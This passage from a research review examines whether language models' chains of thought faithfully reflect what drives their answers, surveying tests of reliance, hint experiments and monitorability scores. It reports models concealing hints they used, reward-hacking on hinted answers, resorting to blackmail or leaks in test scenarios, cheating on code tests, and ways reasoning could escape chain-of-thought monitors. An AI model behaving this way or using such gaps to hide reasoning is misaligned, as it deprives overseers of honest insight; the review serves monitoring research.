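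On three sets of harmful requests, monitorability improved but CIR did not. On one of them, HarmBench, a monitor's balanced accuracy at predicting whether the response would be safe rose from 63.8% to 74.6%. The chains had become less misleading. Among partial chains that led to a safe response, the share containing a plan to comply with the request fell from 68.8% to 23.6%. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) also targets what a reader can predict, by rewarding chains that help another model predict the answers to altered questions. This training raised monitors' accuracy at detecting the influence of cues by 35 points, but a chain can help monitors detect a cue by disclosing it, even if the chain has no effect on the answer.

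## Why different tests of reliance disagree

A model can appear to depend heavily on its chain of thought in one test and hardly at all in another, as the distilled models did. These results are compatible because the tests measure different things. Removing the chain shows whether the model can answer without it, planting an error shows whether the model follows a wrong step, and early answering shows whether the answer is already fixed partway through.

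### One sum, four results

Suppose a shop orders 17 boxes of 24 pencils and 13 boxes of 36, and a model has to find the total number of pencils. It writes "17 × 24 = 408, 13 × 36 = 468, 408 + 468 = 876" and answers 876. The table shows the model's hypothetical responses to four tests.

| Test | Working the model sees | What the model does | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the chain | None | Answers at once | 866 |
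| Plant an error and allow more writing | 17 × 24 = 448 | Redoes the multiplication in writing, gets 408 and carries on | 876 |
| Plant an error and force an answer | 17 × 24 = 448, 13 × 36 = 468 | Adds 448 and 468 | 916 |
| Early answering after two steps | 17 × 24 = 408, 13 × 36 = 468 | Adds 408 and 468 | 876 |

Removing the chain leads to a wrong answer, so the model needs its chain. Yet if the model can keep writing after a planted error, it recovers, and error propagation is zero. This shows only that the model did not depend on the line with the error, not that it can manage without writing, because the recovery took written steps (17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408). Early answering shows that the last of these steps was unnecessary, because the model could do the final addition in one forward pass.

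### Erased chains and bypassed errors

The same distinction helps explain two results that seem to contradict each other. When He and colleagues erased the chain of thought and did not let their reasoning models write any more, scores on competition mathematics fell by 52 to 82 points. Jia and Mu let the model keep writing after the edit, and Gemma 2 9B bypassed 94.5% of single errors on GSM8K.

The two experiments also used different models, and the GSM8K questions were much easier. Neither group ran the other's test on its own models, so we can't tell from the two figures how much of the difference comes from the method.

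Jia and Mu attribute the 94.5% to arithmetic shortcuts, meaning that Gemma reached the answer without using the altered step. That is plausible for a sum like 5 + 3. On longer problems, Gemma may have rewritten the altered step correctly without comment and then relied on the new version. Their test would also count this as bypass.

On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B bypassed 79.7% of the errors when it could keep writing. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) instead measured the same model's confidence in its answer, using a score that is positive when corrupting a step lowers confidence. The score was 97 on GSM8K, 21 on a set of logic questions and 0.6 on a bracket-matching task. The model therefore looks robust on GSM8K by the first measure and highly sensitive by the second. Much of the difference probably arises because the first test let the model repair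 the step in writing, although a fall in confidence also doesn't always change the answer.

### Text the model would not have written

Most tests insert text that the model would be very unlikely to produce. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested whether this matters, using fictional scenarios in which reasoning models often resort to blackmail or leak private information. They inserted sentences meant to discourage these actions, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. The sentences were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in a different context. All three kinds hardly changed how often the models resorted to blackmail or leaked information.

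The researchers then had the model generate many sentences at the same point and picked those with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects than the handwritten sentences and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. In the blackmail scenario, 11% of them had no visible effect on the text that followed, compared with about a quarter of the handwritten ones. The two sets may have differed in content, so how natural the sentences were might not explain the whole difference.

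When an edit to the chain of thought doesn't change a model's answer, the model may therefore have dismissed an odd sentence rather than ignored its reasoning. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) warn in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* that removing the chain can instead overstate how much some models need it, because removal disrupts models trained intensively in a fixed reasoning format more than it disrupts others.

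Jia and Mu accept that no model would spontaneously write some of their edits. They defend the method because agents do receive wrong text from outside. Inserting text the model would not write is the right way to predict how it will respond in those cases, but it is less suitable for finding out how the model uses its own reasoning.

### Steps that come back

Deleting a sentence doesn't necessarily remove its content, because a model that continues writing may state the same idea later. Macar and colleagues therefore regenerated the text repeatedly until the idea no longer reappeared, and measured the effect only in those runs. With simple deletion, all types of sentence in the blackmail chains seemed about equally important. Once the researchers excluded restatements, sentences that formed a plan had the largest effect.

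Repetition within the existing chain causes a similar problem. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models by removing one sentence at a time and, separately, by showing the model one sentence alone. GPT-5.4 wrote five steps about whether a film review containing the words "very, very slow" was negative. Its answer never changed when any one step was removed, and it gave the same answer when shown any one step alone. The paper treats such reasoning as decorative, but if all five steps point to the same answer, removing one still leaves four, so the test can't distinguish a chain that the model ignores from one that repeats itself.

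Calculations usually contain less repetition, since each step supplies a number that the others lack. This may partly explain why removing a step changed the answers of two DeepSeek-R1 models 91% to 93% of the time on mathematics but only 36% to 40% of the time on film reviews.

A model can also use the question to recover what the experimenter removed from its chain of thought. Having the model continue within the same reply, as Jia and Mu do, makes this harder but doesn't prevent it, because the question is still in the model's context. In their apples example, the model corrects itself by going back to the question.

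### Answers left in the text

If an experimenter changes 408 to 448 in the pencil example but leaves the last line intact, the model can copy 876 from that line. *The Last Word Often Wins* concludes that, for chains ending in an explicit answer line, corruption tests find where the answer appears in the text, not where the model computed it. The claim covers open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

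The same paper probed the models as they wrote and found that they had not settled on their answers early. A step can therefore be essential when the model writes it but unimportant once the final line exists. Jia and Mu avoid this problem by deleting everything after the altered step.

### Labels and scores

An experiment's result can depend on how the researchers classify the responses. In one logic problem, Jia and Mu planted a step that evaluated "not True" as True. Gemma wrote out the rest of the expression using the correct value, False, and did not mention the error. Under the automatic judge's instructions, silent corrections like this count as self-correction, but the two human checkers labeled it bypass. Across 500 continuations, the humans' agreed labels matched the automatic ones 96% of the time on whether the error had propagated, but only 76% when the labels also had to distinguish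 bypass from self-correction.

Tests of whether a chain acknowledges a cue also give different results depending on how acknowledgment is judged. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases in which a cue had influenced the model's answer. The share of chains classified as faithful was 74.4% with a search for key phrases, 82.6% with a combination of phrase search and language-model judges, and 69.7% with a stricter judge. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, two of these methods differed by 30.6 percentage points.

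The choice of numerical score also affects the result. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) compared two scores, the fall in the answer's probability and the fall in the logarithm of that probability. If one edit lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.01 and another lowers it to 0.0001, the falls in probability are almost equal, at 0.89 and 0.90, but the falls in its natural logarithm are 4.5 and 9.1. In the paper, the two scores ranked individual cases almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.92 or more. Averaged over many cases, however, one edit could still look twice as powerful as another by the logarithmic score and no different by the probability score.

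### Separating the two routes inside the network

A more direct approach is to examine how information from the question reaches the answer. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, define three properties that a faithful chain should have:

- **Sufficiency:** the chain determines the answer. Formally, the entropy H(a | c), the uncertainty about answer a given chain c, is low.
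- **Completeness:** once the chain is known, the question q adds almost nothing. Formally, the mutual information I(q; a | c) is close to zero.
- **Necessity:** changing the chain changes the answer.

Necessity here means that the model relies on its chain of thought, not that it needs the chain to reach the answer. Necessity and sufficiency are independent. For example, a chain can contain everything needed to predict the answer even if the model took the answer straight from the question.

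The researchers estimate sufficiency by giving the chain to a separate model and measuring how uncertain it is about the answer. For the other two properties, they apply attention masks to the answer's tokens. Blocking the question leaves only the route through the chain, and blocking the chain leaves only the direct route. They compare each result with the model's normal output:

KL-DE = D( P(a | q, c) ‖ P(a | c) )

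KL-Nec = D( P(a | q, c) ‖ P(a | q) )

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose a model normally gives one of two options a probability of 0.9. If blocking the question leaves that probability at 0.9, KL-DE is 0, so the direct route adds nothing. If blocking the chain lowers it to 0.5, KL-Nec is about 0.37.

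The masks separate routes through the network, but this doesn't fully separate the question's influence from that of the written text. The chain's tokens have already attended to the question, so their activations can carry information that the words don't express. For example, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 did calculations at the positions of meaningless filler. A chain can therefore have a low KL-DE even if its text leaves out something important.

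A second pair of measures uses gradients, which measure how much a tiny change to each token's input would affect the model's loss on the answer. Grad-DE is the share of this sensitivity that comes from the question's tokens, and Grad-Nec is the share from the chain's tokens. Because both add up sensitivity over tokens, a long chain might receive a larger share partly because of its length.

### Which measures passed validation

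Jia and colleagues checked their measures by comparing Qwen3-8B with a distilled 14-billion-parameter model on GPQA questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. Four language models judged whether each chain acknowledged the hint's influence. They classified 89.4% of Qwen3's chains and 54.3% of the distilled model's as acknowledging it, so a good measure should rate Qwen3 as more faithful.

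The entropy and gradient measures showed the expected difference between the models. KL-Nec showed a clear difference but in the wrong direction, with higher necessity scores for the distilled model's chains. KL-DE had a further problem on a model trained to repair computer code. When that model was nearly certain of its answers, KL-DE rose and fell with the remaining uncertainty instead of with how much the model used the direct route.

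This is a modest test, because with only two models, a useless measure would rank them correctly half the time. The test also defined the correct ranking by whether the models acknowledged a hint, not by how much they relied on their chains. In earlier experiments, distilled models' chains steered them towards a suggested answer without mentioning the suggestion. KL-Nec may therefore have failed partly because the distilled model did rely more on its chain.

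Jia and colleagues provide better evidence for the gradient measures. They trained a small Gemma model on arithmetic questions with a hint that was right 75% of the time, then changed the hint's value either in the question or in the chain. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the answer depended more and more on the value in the question. With three training methods that weakened the direct route from question to answer, it depended at least as much on the value in the chain as on the one in the question. The gradient measures showed the same pattern.

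Measures that only compare activations need similar checks. Wang and colleagues compared the concepts active with and without a chain of thought. Removing the shared concepts was only 8% more likely to have an above-average effect on the answer when the overlap was above average.

### Probes that predict behaviour but do not control it

Jia and Mu trained probes on Gemma's activations before, at and after the altered step to predict how the model would respond. The best probe for error propagation was right 86.2% of the time. The best probe for bypass was right 79.4% of the time, 12 points better than always guessing the most common outcome. The best probe for telling all three responses apart scored 75.3%.

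These figures depended heavily on the labels. With an earlier set of keyword-based labels, the three-way probe had scored 99.9%, mainly because those labels were closely tied to the kind of edit. Against human labels, the bypass probe was right 66.7% of the time, compared with 60.6% for always guessing bypass.

They then tried to change the model's behaviour by steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to the activations while the model writes. They added the pattern that the probe associated with error propagation, at strengths from −10 to +10. None of the 726 bypass runs turned into errors. Runs in which the model had followed the error still ended in a wrong answer about 94% of the time. Random patterns had just as little effect. Combining eight patterns at the strongest setting changed 14 of 57 error-propagating cases (about 25%) but had almost no effect on bypass.

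The probes may have detected something that accompanies the behaviour without causing it, such as signs that the question is hard. Alternatively, the behaviour may have an internal cause that adding a fixed pattern can't change. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that an accurate probe is not enough to identify a mechanism.

### Expert labels as a reference

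*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared tests with human judgement. Two experts labelled more than 1,000 chains by four models as faithful or unfaithful. The questions came from AQuA, LogiQA, TruthfulQA and the biomedical part of Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers applied eleven detection methods, including early answering, removing steps and adding mistakes, and treated an unchanged answer as a sign of unfaithfulness.

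They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The table shows their results averaged over the four models.

| Test | AQuA | LogiQA | TruthfulQA | Biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding mistakes | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Removing steps | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Early answering | 0.13 | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Many of these values are hard to distinguish from chance, since random guesses scored between −0.21 and 0.07 for individual models. Agreement was best on AQuA, where the steps of a calculation depend closely on one another. A language model that read each chain and judged its faithfulness did much better, with a kappa of 0.30 to 0.67 on AQuA and LogiQA.

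These results don't show that the reliance tests are wrong, because the experts saw only the text and looked for signs such as skipped steps, one-sided explanations and unexplained reversals. A model can rely completely on a chain that skips a step, or ignore one that has no visible flaws. The language-model judge had the same text and very similar criteria, so it is unsurprising that it agreed with the experts more closely.

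Some labels are also debatable. In one case, a model wrote that "coma" comes from a Greek word for deep sleep and concluded that it did not originally stand for a phrase. The two experts marked this as overturning earlier reasoning without explanation, although the conclusion seems to follow. They agreed closely (kappa of 0.81 to 0.97), but only after discussing their disagreements and discarding the cases they could not resolve.

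### Models trained to reason after the fact

Liu and colleagues created a more objective reference by training models to use their chains of thought in known ways. They started with OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, and three kinds of puzzle: rearranging a string of 0s and 1s, calculating dates, and finding the largest connected region in a grid. Another model, Qwen3-4B, solved at most 18% of these puzzles without a chain of thought and more than 90% with one.

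To produce post-hoc reasoning, researchers put the correct answer in the prompt and trained the model to write a plausible solution before repeating the answer. They trained a second version to write its reasoning in a code, with substitutes for numbers and key terms, and a third to write about an unrelated puzzle before giving the answer.

The researchers compared the probability of each answer after the original chain, p, with its probability after an intervention, p′. For removing the chain, the score is

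necessity = (log p − log p′) / −(log p + log p′)

If removing the chain lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.01, necessity is about 0.96, and if the probability doesn't change, necessity is 0. Two other interventions were scored similarly: paraphrasing the chain, and replacing it with reasoning of the same length about another puzzle.

Each score detected its intended problem. The necessity score fell in the post-hoc model, paraphrasing disrupted the coded reasoning, and irrelevant text did less harm to the model trained to write such text. But the signals appeared at different stages of training, and on the grid puzzle the effect of paraphrasing later weakened. The coded and irrelevant-text models also had trouble staying accurate, which may have distorted some scores.

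The post-hoc test was an easy one for the score. When Liu and colleagues removed the chain, they left the correct answer in the prompt, so the model only had to copy it. Any useful measure of necessity should be low in that case. But the result doesn't show how well the score detects a model that works out the answer internally and then writes a justification, a case that is harder to create on purpose.

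### Choosing a test

The most suitable test depends on what someone wants to know about the model.

| Question | Test | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model answer without a chain? | Remove the chain and force an immediate answer | The model may have little practice at answering this way |
| Will a wrong step cause a wrong answer? | Alter one step, delete the rest and let the model continue | Recovery may itself depend on writing |
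| When does the answer settle? | Force answers at successive points and compare them with a probe | Early forced answers can be placeholders |
| Does a particular idea affect the outcome? | Regenerate the text until the idea stays absent | It takes many samples |
| Does the exact wording matter? | Paraphrase the chain | An answer stated in the text survives paraphrasing |
| Does the question affect the answer directly? | Use attention masks or gradients | It requires access to the model's internals |

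Someone deciding whether an agent can safely read faulty tool results should plant errors and let the agent continue, because it will face that situation in use. Removing the chain of thought is the better test for someone worried that a model could plan an attack without writing the plan down, because even a model that corrects every planted error may or may not be able to plan without writing.

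## What written reasoning reveals about the causes of an answer

People usually read a chain of thought to find out why the model gave its answer. Tests of reliance don't show what led the model to write that text. To check whether chains include the real causes, researchers add a known cause to the question, confirm that it changes the answer, and look for a mention of it in the chain.

### Hints that models use without mentioning

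Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. Before the real multiple-choice question, they showed models several solved ones, with the options arranged so that the correct answer always had the same letter. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter for the real question too, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong options and never mentioned the pattern.

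An online essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, explains what can be learned by comparing prompts with and without a particular feature. The simplest hypothesis is that the question affects the answer only through the chain of thought. If the feature changes the answer but none of the chains mention it, the comparison holds the chain roughly constant and suggests that the hypothesis is false. But a chain that argues for B still differs from one that argues for C, so the feature could have changed the answer through the chain without being mentioned in it.

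In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on the reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Some questions included a professor's remark like those Lewis-Lim and colleagues used, and others included invented metadata that contained an answer. Others included a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, followed by the answer. Anthropic compares the test to slipping a student a note before an exam and checking whether the student admits to using it.

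Averaged over all types of hint, Claude mentioned a hint that had influenced its answer 25% of the time, and R1 did so 39% of the time. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, Claude's rate was 41% and R1's was 19%. The chains that omitted the hint were much longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

The researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this on more than 99% of prompts, but in most test scenarios they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Anthropic gives the example of a medical question about what increases the risk of cancer, with a hint that the answer is fish. The model writes a long argument for fish and never mentions the hint.

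The measured rate at which models acknowledge hints depends on which model judges the chains. A later replication found that R1 acknowledged hints far more often than the 2025 experiment had reported, and an older and a newer judge model classified the same chains differently. The replication also found that newer Claude models follow wrong hints less often than older ones, though they still follow some.

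These hints reveal the answer. A model given "the answer is C" can use it in a single forward pass, without mentioning the hint in its chain of thought. The experiments therefore test a case in which the chain of thought is optional. Anthropic acknowledges that its questions were not hard enough to require one, and suggests that on harder tasks a model might have to write down its true reasoning.

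In Anthropic's own results, the models mentioned hints less often on harder questions, which seems to count against that suggestion. But a harder question does not make the hint harder to use. The hint is more useful to a model that can't solve the question, and using it still requires no written steps.

Anthropic also trained Claude on difficult mathematics and coding problems, expecting it to use its chain of thought more and therefore mention hints more often. The mention rate first rose by 63% of its starting value on MMLU and 41% on GPQA, then levelled off at 28% and 20% respectively. The training may have taught Claude to use its chain for hard problems, but the hints were as easy to use as before.

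### Whether a chain can omit the hint and still be faithful

Zaman and Srivastava argue that hint experiments fail to distinguish incomplete chains of thought from unfaithful ones. As in earlier experiments, the three small Llama and Gemma models they tested left the hint out of their reasoning in at least 80% of the cases where it had changed their answer. The researchers then looked for signs that these chains had still contributed to the answer.

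Researchers replaced each chain of thought that didn't mention the hint with three dots and checked whether the model's answer changed. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many of the settings, and in 60% for one Llama model when black squares marked the suggested option. This shows that the models relied on some of these chains, but it doesn't show that the chains were accurate.

They also asked whether a model that left out the hint once would mention it on another attempt. For each question they sampled 128 chains and kept the n chains that led to the hinted answer. If c of these mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen chains mentions it is

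faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 10 chains of which 2 mention the hint, a choice of three gives 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. For the professor's remark, Gemma 3 4B reached almost 0.9 with 16 chains, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. For the metadata and the black squares, extra chains made little difference.

Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as evidence that many chains were incomplete, since more attempts would not help if the chains were unfaithful. The result is less reassuring for someone who reads only one chain. If every chain had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 chains would include at least one mention about 89% of the time. A mention rate close to zero would also produce an almost flat curve, so the difference between hints may reflect only how often models mention each kind.

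Their third test splits the hint's effect into two parts, much as Paul and colleagues did with swapped questions and chains. If h is the hinted answer, then

direct effect = P(h | hinted question, original chain) − P(h | original question, original chain)

indirect effect = P(h | original question, hinted chain) − P(h | original question, original chain)

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model gives the hinted answer with probability 0.10 when the question contains no hint. Adding the hint but keeping the original chain of thought raises the probability to 0.30, so the hint's direct effect is 0.20. Keeping the original question but inserting the chain the model wrote after seeing the hint raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.45, so the indirect effect is 0.35.

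For the professor's remark, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on every task, even though the professor was never named in the chains of thought. The direct effect was generally larger for the metadata, and the indirect effect was generally larger for the black squares. This makes sense because the answer is explicit in the metadata but only implied by the squares.

The chains that did not mention the hint therefore helped lead the model to the hinted answer. They would still mislead a reader, because they present that answer as following from the question and give no sign that it came from the hint.

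The researchers also used a language model to identify mentions of the hint, and it did this poorly. Only 36% of the chains it marked as mentioning the hint actually did, and it found only 31% of the true mentions. The researchers repeated the three-dots test on chains that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusion held. They did not apply this check to the repeated sampling, where false mentions would accumulate as the number of chains grew.

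### Reasoning as computation and as rationalisation

In 2025, Emmons and colleagues offered a different explanation for why some chains of thought omit a cause of the answer. As Bürger and colleagues summarise it, a chain may be a rationalisation (post-hoc reasoning) if the model does not need it, but if the model does need it, the chain is part of the computation and gives a monitor useful information. In Emmons and colleagues' experiments, models had great difficulty hiding reasoning from a monitor when they needed to write that reasoning out.

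Korbak and colleagues make a related argument about dangerous behaviour, in three steps:

1. The most severe harms, such as sabotage that has to escape detection, probably require sophisticated planning.
2. Long planning needs working memory, and because of the limited depth of a forward pass, a transformer has to keep some of it in the chain.
3. Models learn from human text and tend to use words with their ordinary meanings, so a person can read what they write.

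Korbak and colleagues call the last two steps together the externalised reasoning property. It implies that a monitor should be able to see at least part of a long plan. Models also tend to write down reasoning they don't need to, which gives a monitor more chances to see what they plan. Korbak and colleagues consider this tendency less dependable, because training or a model's awareness of the monitor could remove it.

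Even when a task requires a model to write out some of its reasoning, the incriminating part may not appear in the chain of thought. It is an open question whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning, and as models do more reasoning in their activations, fewer tasks will require a chain of thought. When a task doesn't require one, a harmless-looking chain is not strong evidence that the model is safe.

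METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested the distinction in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) by making the hints harder to use. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B mathematics problems that each model had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers, not multiple-choice letters, so the models were very unlikely to guess them, and a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue.

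The 131 clues ranged from plain statements to small puzzles. In one puzzle, an email says the answer is 4 more than the solution to a brainteaser about a donkey that eats 3 inches of a piece of pasta and leaves 8 inches. The pasta was 11 inches long, so the answer is 15. METR estimated how likely each model was to solve each clue without a chain of thought, and counted a clue as requiring one if the chance was at most 1%.

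In 21,272 runs with difficult clues, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed the main steps of solving the clue nor mentioned using it. This standard is looser than Anthropic's because showing the steps is enough. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This reasoning passes METR's standard because it shows the steps, but it fails Anthropic's because it gives a false source for the calculation. By Anthropic's standard, the models were not reliably faithful even with difficult clues.

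The models could not solve these clues without writing, so we would expect the steps to be somewhere in the text. The more informative finding is that a reader could understand them. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually ignored the clues, so METR wrote an unusual prompt that made models use them, and the prompt may also have made them more open about doing so.

METR also had OpenAI's o3 read each problem and chain without seeing the clue and judge whether the first model had used one. It identified 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that had not. It did almost as well with the easiest clues, which the chains often did not mention. This is probably because a chain looks suspicious when it reaches the right answer to a very hard problem without deriving it. On an easier question, a model can write a plausible argument for the hinted option, so that sign would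 be missing.

### Four levels of need

Bürger and colleagues argue that a model may need its chain of thought for one part of a task but not for the part that the monitor is looking for. They therefore consider it too simple to divide chains into needed and unneeded, and distinguish four levels of need. The table illustrates these levels with a model that diagnoses a patient and a monitor that has to find out whether the patient's age influenced the diagnosis.

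| Level | What the chain is needed for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The diagnosis is easy enough to make without a chain |
| 1 | The answer | The model must convert laboratory values in writing, but can then take age into account in one forward pass |
| 2 | Processing the monitored property | Age slightly biases many steps of the written reasoning, and the model could not apply it separately |
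| 3.m | At least m consecutive forward passes devoted mainly to the property | The model has to reason about age at length |

Each level includes the requirements of the one above it in the table. The difference between levels 1 and 3.m matters for detecting bad behaviour. A model might need to write a long chain to discover that it can't solve a programming task honestly. If it can then cheat by copying the expected test results into the program, it may need no further reasoning to decide to do so. The decision to cheat might therefore never appear in the chain, even though the chain was necessary for the program. A cheat that takes many steps to plan would be much harder to leave out.

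At level 0, a chain of thought may omit an important influence because the model is rationalising an answer it already has. From level 1 upwards, the model has no answer before it starts to write, so any such omissions must have another cause.

### Scoring influence that the chain omits

To look for such cases, Bürger and colleagues compare how often a model gives a certain answer with and without one attribute in the question, such as the patient's sex. The model writes a chain both times. Let p₁₁ be the probability of the answer when the attribute is present, and p₀₁ the probability when it is absent. The excess fraction, a measure from epidemiology, is

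R = (p₁₁ − p₀₁) / p₁₁

with R set to 0 if the attribute makes the answer less likely. R is the smallest share of these answers that the attribute must have influenced.

For example, if p₁₁ = 0.50 and p₀₁ = 0.38, the model gives the answer in 500 of 1,000 runs with the attribute, and would have given it in about 380 without the attribute. At least 120 of the 500 answers therefore depended on the attribute, so R = 120/500 = 0.24. The true share may be higher, because the attribute may also have influenced answers that the model would otherwise have reached by another route.

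The researchers then measure the mention rate, which is the share of those 500 answers whose chains use the attribute as a reason. The monitorability score is

M = mention rate / R

with a maximum of 1. If the mention rate is 1%, only 5 chains name an attribute that influenced at least 120 answers, and the score is 0.01/0.24, or about 0.04. Any score below 1 means that the chains name the attribute less often than it must have mattered.

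The score has two versions. M₀ covers every case in which the attribute raises the probability of the answer by more than 8 points, whether or not the model needs its chain. M₁ covers only the cases among these in which the model would give the answer less than 1% of the time without a chain. Rationalisation could explain a low M₀ but not a low M₁.

Both versions describe a set of runs as a whole. They can't show which individual answers the attribute influenced, because random sampling can change an answer between two runs even if the attribute played no part. The scores also don't penalise false claims of influence, so a model that always named every attribute as a reason would score 1.

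### Sex and thyroxine in the thyroid diagnoses

In the thyroid task, the model is given 22 attributes for each patient and must choose one of ten conditions. The main results come from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Another language model judged the chains of thought. It counted an attribute as mentioned only if the reasoning used it, because models often begin by restating the whole record. The judge agreed with the researchers 95% of the time on the thyroid chains they labelled by hand.

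The 19% found for the patient's sex is the excess fraction R among correct answers that needed a chain. R was 24% for a clinical attribute called "query on thyroxine". Both attributes had an M₁ close to zero because they almost never appeared as reasons in the chains. These percentages are averages over patients for whom the attribute had an effect of more than 8 points, so they don't show how common such influence is among all patients.

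Bürger and colleagues compare stating an attribute with leaving it out, not male patients with female patients. In the published examples, the thyroxine line reads "The patient does not have a query about thyroxine use." This line gives so little information that it is odd for it to make a correct diagnosis more likely, and the model may partly have been reacting to the extra wording. To guard against accidents of wording, they require an effect in more than five patients with the same diagnosis, but the same sentence could affect the diagnoses of many patients in the same way.

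Other tasks gave similar results. On synthetic patients with 48 possible conditions, age and sex had M₁ scores well below 1. On multiple-choice questions with hints, Qwen3-8B could give the hinted answer without a chain, so M₁ did not apply. Two smaller models sometimes needed a chain to reach it, and their scores were also below 1. This suggests that rationalisation does not explain every unmentioned hint either.

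### Whether the influence enters at the end

These results establish level 1, at which the model needs a chain to reach the diagnosis but might still take sex into account separately. Bürger and colleagues tested this by adding the attribute at the last moment:

1. They took chains that the model had written without seeing the attribute.
2. They used early answering at 20 points in each chain to find where the answer settled.
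3. At that point they added the attribute to the question, but kept the chain's words and stored activations as they were. The model then had one forward pass in which to use it.

If the model could apply the attribute separately, the probability of the correct answer should have risen nearly as much as it did when the attribute was there from the start. It rose by only about 7% of that amount for sex and 14% for the thyroxine query. Most of the attribute's influence must therefore have come from its effect on the reasoning as the model wrote it, which is evidence for level 2.

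When the researchers fixed only the words and let the model recompute the activations, the figures were 8% and 22%. So for the thyroxine query, some of the influence could pass through the activations at the chain-of-thought tokens even though the words had not changed.

This part of the evidence is thinner than the rest because it covers a single diagnosis, with 13 patients for sex and 14 for the thyroxine query. The timing of the addition may also matter. By the time the answer has settled, the written reasoning already supports it, so a late addition may do little to change it.

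Bürger and colleagues suggest three ways an attribute could influence a necessary chain without appearing in it. It could slightly bias each step. The model could use it implicitly, for example by applying different normal ranges to men and women without writing this down. Or the model could reason about it internally and leave that reasoning out of the chain. They did not test which of these happened. Implicit use would be fairly harmless, since a doctor might do the same, but omitted reasoning would be the most worrying for monitoring.

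The study also tested only benign tasks. Its largest model had 31 billion parameters because the experiments took thousands of hours on specialised processors. The scores rest on the assumption that an attribute with a noticeable, consistent effect is among the key factors that a chain should name. But such an attribute might change the answer only when the decision is close, and a short explanation could then reasonably omit it.

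Even so, the thyroid results are hard to reconcile with the claim that chains become monitorable whenever a model needs them, though they are compatible with a narrower claim. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work at level 3.m if m is large enough, and they think the experiments by Emmons and colleagues were very likely at that level. METR's difficult clues fit the same pattern, because the models had to work through the clues themselves in writing.

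### Cues that arithmetic can refute

A small 2026 study tested whether models are harder to mislead when they need a chain of thought. It gave three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters a false cue, such as a user's remark that they had already worked out the answer. On GSM8K math problems, the cue changed at most 2.2% of answers. On questions that mainly required recall or common sense, it changed between 4% and 41%, depending on the model. The most easily misled model, Gemma 3 4B, acknowledged the cue in only 1 of the 489 recall answers that the cue changed.

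How much a model needs its chain of thought may not explain the difference. A model can check a suggested number on GSM8K by doing the calculation, but it can't check a suggested letter on a multiple-choice question in the same way. The study could not separate these explanations. It also could not show whether models mention cues more often when they need a chain of thought, because the cue changed only 13 GSM8K answers across all three models.

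### The case against treating chains as explanations

Barez and colleagues make the most developed case against relying on chains as explanations. They set four criteria for a faithful one:

- Causal relevance: each step affects the answer.
- Causal dependence: the answer really follows from the reasoning, not from something else.
- Completeness: the chain includes every critical cause.
- Soundness: the reasoning is valid.

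Barez and colleagues give the example of a right triangle whose two shorter sides are 5 and 12 cm. The model finds the third side, 13 cm, and adds all three to get a perimeter of 30 cm. If the prompt contains a false note that the sum is 32, and the model gives 32 as its answer without mentioning the note, the answer no longer depends on the steps it wrote. If the model writes 16 for the third side but later uses 13, it has corrected the mistake without writing the correction down. They report that researchers have found such unstated corrections in practice.

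The criteria are stricter than necessary in some places. Barez and colleagues test relevance by replacing a step with its opposite and checking whether the answer changes. A reasoning model that notices the error and corrects it in writing would fail that test, even if it needed the chain to do so. They also call the four criteria jointly necessary, although they accept that a faithful chain can be unsound if the model itself reasons badly.

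Their main argument is that a chain of thought is structured differently from the model's computation. A transformer processes many things in parallel, often reaching the same result by several routes, while a chain presents a single sequence of steps. For example, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by looking up an approximate sum for numbers of about that size. When asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one. However, the model gave this explanation after answering, so it was not a chain written to reach the answer.

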